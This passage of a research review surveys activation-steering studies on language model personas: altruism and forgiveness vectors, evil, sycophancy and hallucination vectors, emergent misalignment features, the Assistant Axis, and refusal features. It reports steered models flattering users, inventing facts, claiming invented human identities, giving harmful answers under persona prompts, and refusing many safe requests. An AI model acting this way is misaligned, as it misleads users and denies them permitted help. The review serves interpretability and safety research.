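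Steering did change choices in Sun and Zhang's *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026). They made an altruism vector for Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the four models in the risk experiment, by contrasting altruistic and non-altruistic answers to 50 moral dilemmas. In one of the money-sharing games the model then played, it decided how much of $100 to give to another player, who had no say. It gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 at a strength of 3.

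The language also changed. At this strength, the model used the word "kind" 1.1 times per reply, compared with 0.02 without steering. At a strength of −3, which pushes the model away from altruism, it used "utility" 1.5 times per reply.

Altruism could be easier to steer than risk-taking, or the moral dilemmas may have been closer to the games, since they included questions about charitable giving. Some of the generosity may also come from a general disturbance to the model rather than from altruism. Pushing the model away from altruism made it slightly more selfish at first, but beyond a strength of −2, its offers rose in two of the games, so a hard push in either direction may make it give more. Random vectors of the same size, which Kocielnik and colleagues used, would help to measure the effect of disturbance.

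A vector for forgiveness separated tone from behaviour more clearly. As Sun and Zhang increased the vector's strength, GPT-4.1 mini rated the replies as more forgiving in every game. But the model's choices became less forgiving in several games, including one where the other player had betrayed its trust. The model wrote at length about rebuilding confidence but sent a cautious sum of around $30.

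### Persona vectors and misaligned personas

"Persona Vectors" (2025) focuses on evil, sycophancy and hallucination, but also tests politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. Steering a model towards evil made it talk about unethical acts, steering towards sycophancy made it flatter the user, and steering towards hallucination made it invent information.

Some of these effects are better evidence of a change in behaviour than others. Hallucination passes the plain-English test because invented information is false in any style. Sycophancy passes if the model agrees with a false claim, but not if it only adds compliments. Talk of unethical acts is a change in content, but it doesn't show that the model would carry them out if it had the means. Politeness and humour are closest to pirate speech, and it would be useful to measure whether a politer or funnier model gives different answers.

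The effect on general ability depended on when the researchers steered the model. Subtracting a persona vector during text generation, after the model had been fine-tuned on flawed data, reduced the unwanted trait but could also lower the model's MMLU score. Adding the vector during fine-tuning, so that training had to shift the model less in that direction, prevented much of the shift towards the trait with little or no loss on MMLU.

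Misaligned persona features have a stronger link to behaviour. Fine-tuning a chat model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as wrong medical advice, can make it give harmful or hostile replies on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Researchers traced this partly to a few features in GPT-4o for undesirable characters, including toxic and sarcastic ones. Later experiments found similar features in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

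Raising a feature for an evil character in Llama 3.1 8B changed the model's choices as well as its tone. When asked to pick historical figures for a dinner party, it chose dictators and a serial killer. In a test with less room for tone, the experimenters gave the models 32 questions, each with one acceptable and one misaligned answer, and measured how far each feature moved the probability of the misaligned one. They warned that a feature that only favours the letter A could also do well on this test.

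Switching features off gave clearer evidence. The experimenters set ten of them to zero at a single layer of each fine-tuned model, and the rate of misaligned replies fell considerably while the text stayed coherent. The rate didn't fall to zero, so other parts of the model must also contribute.

One of these features, sarcasm, is largely a style. Training on bad advice apparently strengthened both a sarcastic voice and hostile attitudes, but these were separate features, and some of them also rose, though less, when the training data contained good medical advice. To show that sarcasm causes hostility, researchers would have to strengthen only the sarcasm feature in an ordinary chat model and find that its choices became more hostile.

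### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, compared a much larger set of characters. They used system prompts to have Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and asked each role the same 240 questions. They then averaged the activations over each role's replies to get a vector for that role. Only 4 to 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70 per cent of the differences between the vectors.

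The direction of greatest variation ran from fantastical characters to professional ones, with the model's ordinary assistant persona near the professional end. To isolate it, the researchers subtracted the average role vector from the assistant's average activations and called the result the Assistant Axis.

They then steered the models along the axis while system prompts gave them professional roles such as lawyer or debugger. Without steering, the models typically accepted the role but still described themselves as AI systems. Moderate steering away from the assistant made them more likely to claim another identity. Qwen often invented a human biography. In the role of an economist, for example, it said it was born in São Paulo. Gemma more often claimed nonhuman identities, while Llama claimed human and nonhuman ones about equally. At extreme settings, Llama and Gemma switched to a mystical,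 theatrical voice.

Steering could change a model's claimed identity without conspicuously changing its style. In one reply, a steered Qwen model introduces itself as "Alex Carter", a software developer with over ten years of experience, in ordinary professional English. In Goodfire's second tutorial, the model used thick pirate dialect but still called itself a helpful assistant. The two cases involve different models and different kinds of vector, but they suggest that one can change without the other.

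Steering along the axis also changed what the models would do. Lu and colleagues used prompts that assign a persona likely to comply with harmful requests. With these prompts, the models gave harmful replies 65 to 89 per cent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 per cent for the same questions without a persona. Steering towards the assistant reduced harmful replies significantly, usually because the model redirected the user to something harmless, while steering away from it increased them slightly.

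Distance from the assistant only partly predicts behaviour. The researchers had the models play a role for one turn and then respond to an unrelated harmful request. Models playing roles further from the assistant tended to give more harmful answers, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But they complied more often as a demon than as an angel, although the two roles are about equally far from the assistant, so behaviour depended partly on who the character was as well as how theatrical it was.

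For Qwen, the pirate is among the five roles least similar to the ordinary assistant, along with the poet, the comedian, the leviathan and the eldritch being. Raising a pirate feature may therefore push a model away from its assistant persona as a side effect. This would be easy to check in Llama 3.3 70B, since Goodfire has released its autoencoder for that model and Lu and colleagues computed an assistant axis at every layer. If the pirate feature's direction pointed partly away from the assistant, one could remove that part and see whether the model still talked like a pirate.

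A related edit shows that holding a model near its assistant persona needn't harm its abilities. Whenever the activations fell below a typical value along the axis, the researchers raised them back to it:

h' = h + max(τ − h·v, 0)·v

The unit-length vector v is the axis, and τ is the minimum value. The edit usually does nothing. Applying it to 8 layers of Qwen and 16 of Llama cut harmful replies to the persona prompts by nearly 60 per cent without lowering performance across tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and emotional intelligence. Nobody appears to have combined it with a pirate feature, which would show whether a model can keep the dialect while otherwise staying close to the assistant.

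### Refusal features as a contrast

Refusal is a behaviour, so a refusal feature shows the effects of steering behaviour directly. When O'Brien and colleagues clamped one in Phi-3 Mini, the model refused more unsafe requests, but it also refused more safe ones and did worse on tests unrelated to safety. A system prompt asking the model to consider safety left those test scores almost unchanged. The prompt raised refusals less than the feature did on Wild Guard, the set of requests in the table, but more on XSTest, where refusals of safe requests rose from 21.6 per cent to 55.2 per cent with the prompt and to 45.6 per cent with the feature clamped at 12.

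| Phi-3 Mini, per cent | No change | System prompt | Feature at 10 | Feature at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests refused (Wild Guard) | 58.3 | 69.5 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
| Safe requests refused (Wild Guard) | 6.0 | 18.1 | 40.6 | 68.4 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8 | 68.0 | 58.6 | 36.0 |
| Avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | 65.0 | 67.2 | 60.1 | 53.8 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5 | 83.5 | 70.0 | 35.6 |

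The steered model answered the test questions instead of refusing them, but on MMLU it chose option C far more often than any other. It scored 36 per cent, while always choosing C would score about 25 per cent, which suggests that its answers had come to depend less on the content of the questions.

The philosophy feature, which has no obvious connection with refusal, could lower the scores even more than steering towards safety did. Accuracy also fell in Llama 3.1 8B when its refusal feature was active, from 68 to 59 per cent on MMLU and from 79 to 61 per cent on GSM8K.

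A changed answer isn't enough to show that a model steered towards pirate speech has adopted a pirate's outlook. If the model seems more tolerant of theft on a multiple-choice test, it may only be choosing option C more often, regardless of what the option says. Shuffling the options would reveal this, and arithmetic questions would show whether the model can still answer reliably. A real change of attitude should affect its answers about theft but not its arithmetic.

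### A bundle or a surface

On one view, a language model learns a persona's style, opinions and behaviour together, because in its training text people who talk in a certain way also tend to hold certain views and behave in certain ways. The most efficient way to predict a pirate's next words would then be to represent the whole character, including his views on stealing. Raising a pirate feature would therefore also bring in some of those views, even if the person steering wanted only the accent.

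Several findings fit this view. The 275 roles differ along only a few main directions, which suggests that models reuse the same components for many characters. In Lu and colleagues' simulated conversations, requests for a particular authorial voice, such as a rougher, more ironic one, were among the messages that moved models away from the assistant persona. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites a finding by Bhandari and colleagues that steering directions for the Big Five personality traits are geometrically dependent. If the directions overlap, steering a model along one trait also moves it along others.

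Most of this evidence does not isolate style. The system prompts for the 275 roles were instructions to be a character, not just to sound like one, so a vector made from the replies will contain voice, identity and attitudes, even if the model could have represented them separately. The overlap between personality traits is also weak evidence about dialect, which is not a personality trait.

The rival view is that a model can change its style and leave everything else in place. Chat models regularly do this when a user asks for a plain explanation in pirate speech. The corrections by Adarsh and colleagues support this view, since they usually restored the formality or technical vocabulary of a reply without changing the preferred option. The autoencoder features that imitated one translator of a novel rather than another also support it, because both translators were conveying the same story.

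In their risk-taking experiments, Kocielnik and colleagues separated a model's description of itself from its choices. Both differ from style, so the results don't directly test whether behaviour changes along with style. They do show that a character's traits, even if they are linked, can change separately. A vector made from descriptions of a character changed the character's account of itself but not how it played. Similarly, a pirate feature might make a model boast like a pirate without making it more willing to steal.

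Each view could be right at a different steering strength. In Goodfire's Andromeda series, the model wrote fully in dialect while most of its facts were still correct, and the facts disappeared at higher settings. Attitudes might also change only at higher settings. The answer may also depend on the vector, since a feature labelled for role-play seems more likely to bring in a character's opinions than one labelled for language.

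A fair comparison would use two pirate vectors in the same model. Researchers would derive one from replies in which the model played a pirate freely, and the other from ordinary answers rewritten in dialect with their content unchanged. They would adjust the vectors' strengths until readers found the two dialects equally heavy, then ask both versions of the model about theft, risk and honesty. If pirate style alone doesn't affect behaviour, only the role-playing vector should change the answers. If the vector from the rewritten answers also makes the model more tolerant of theft, the model has linked the dialect to that attitude on its own.
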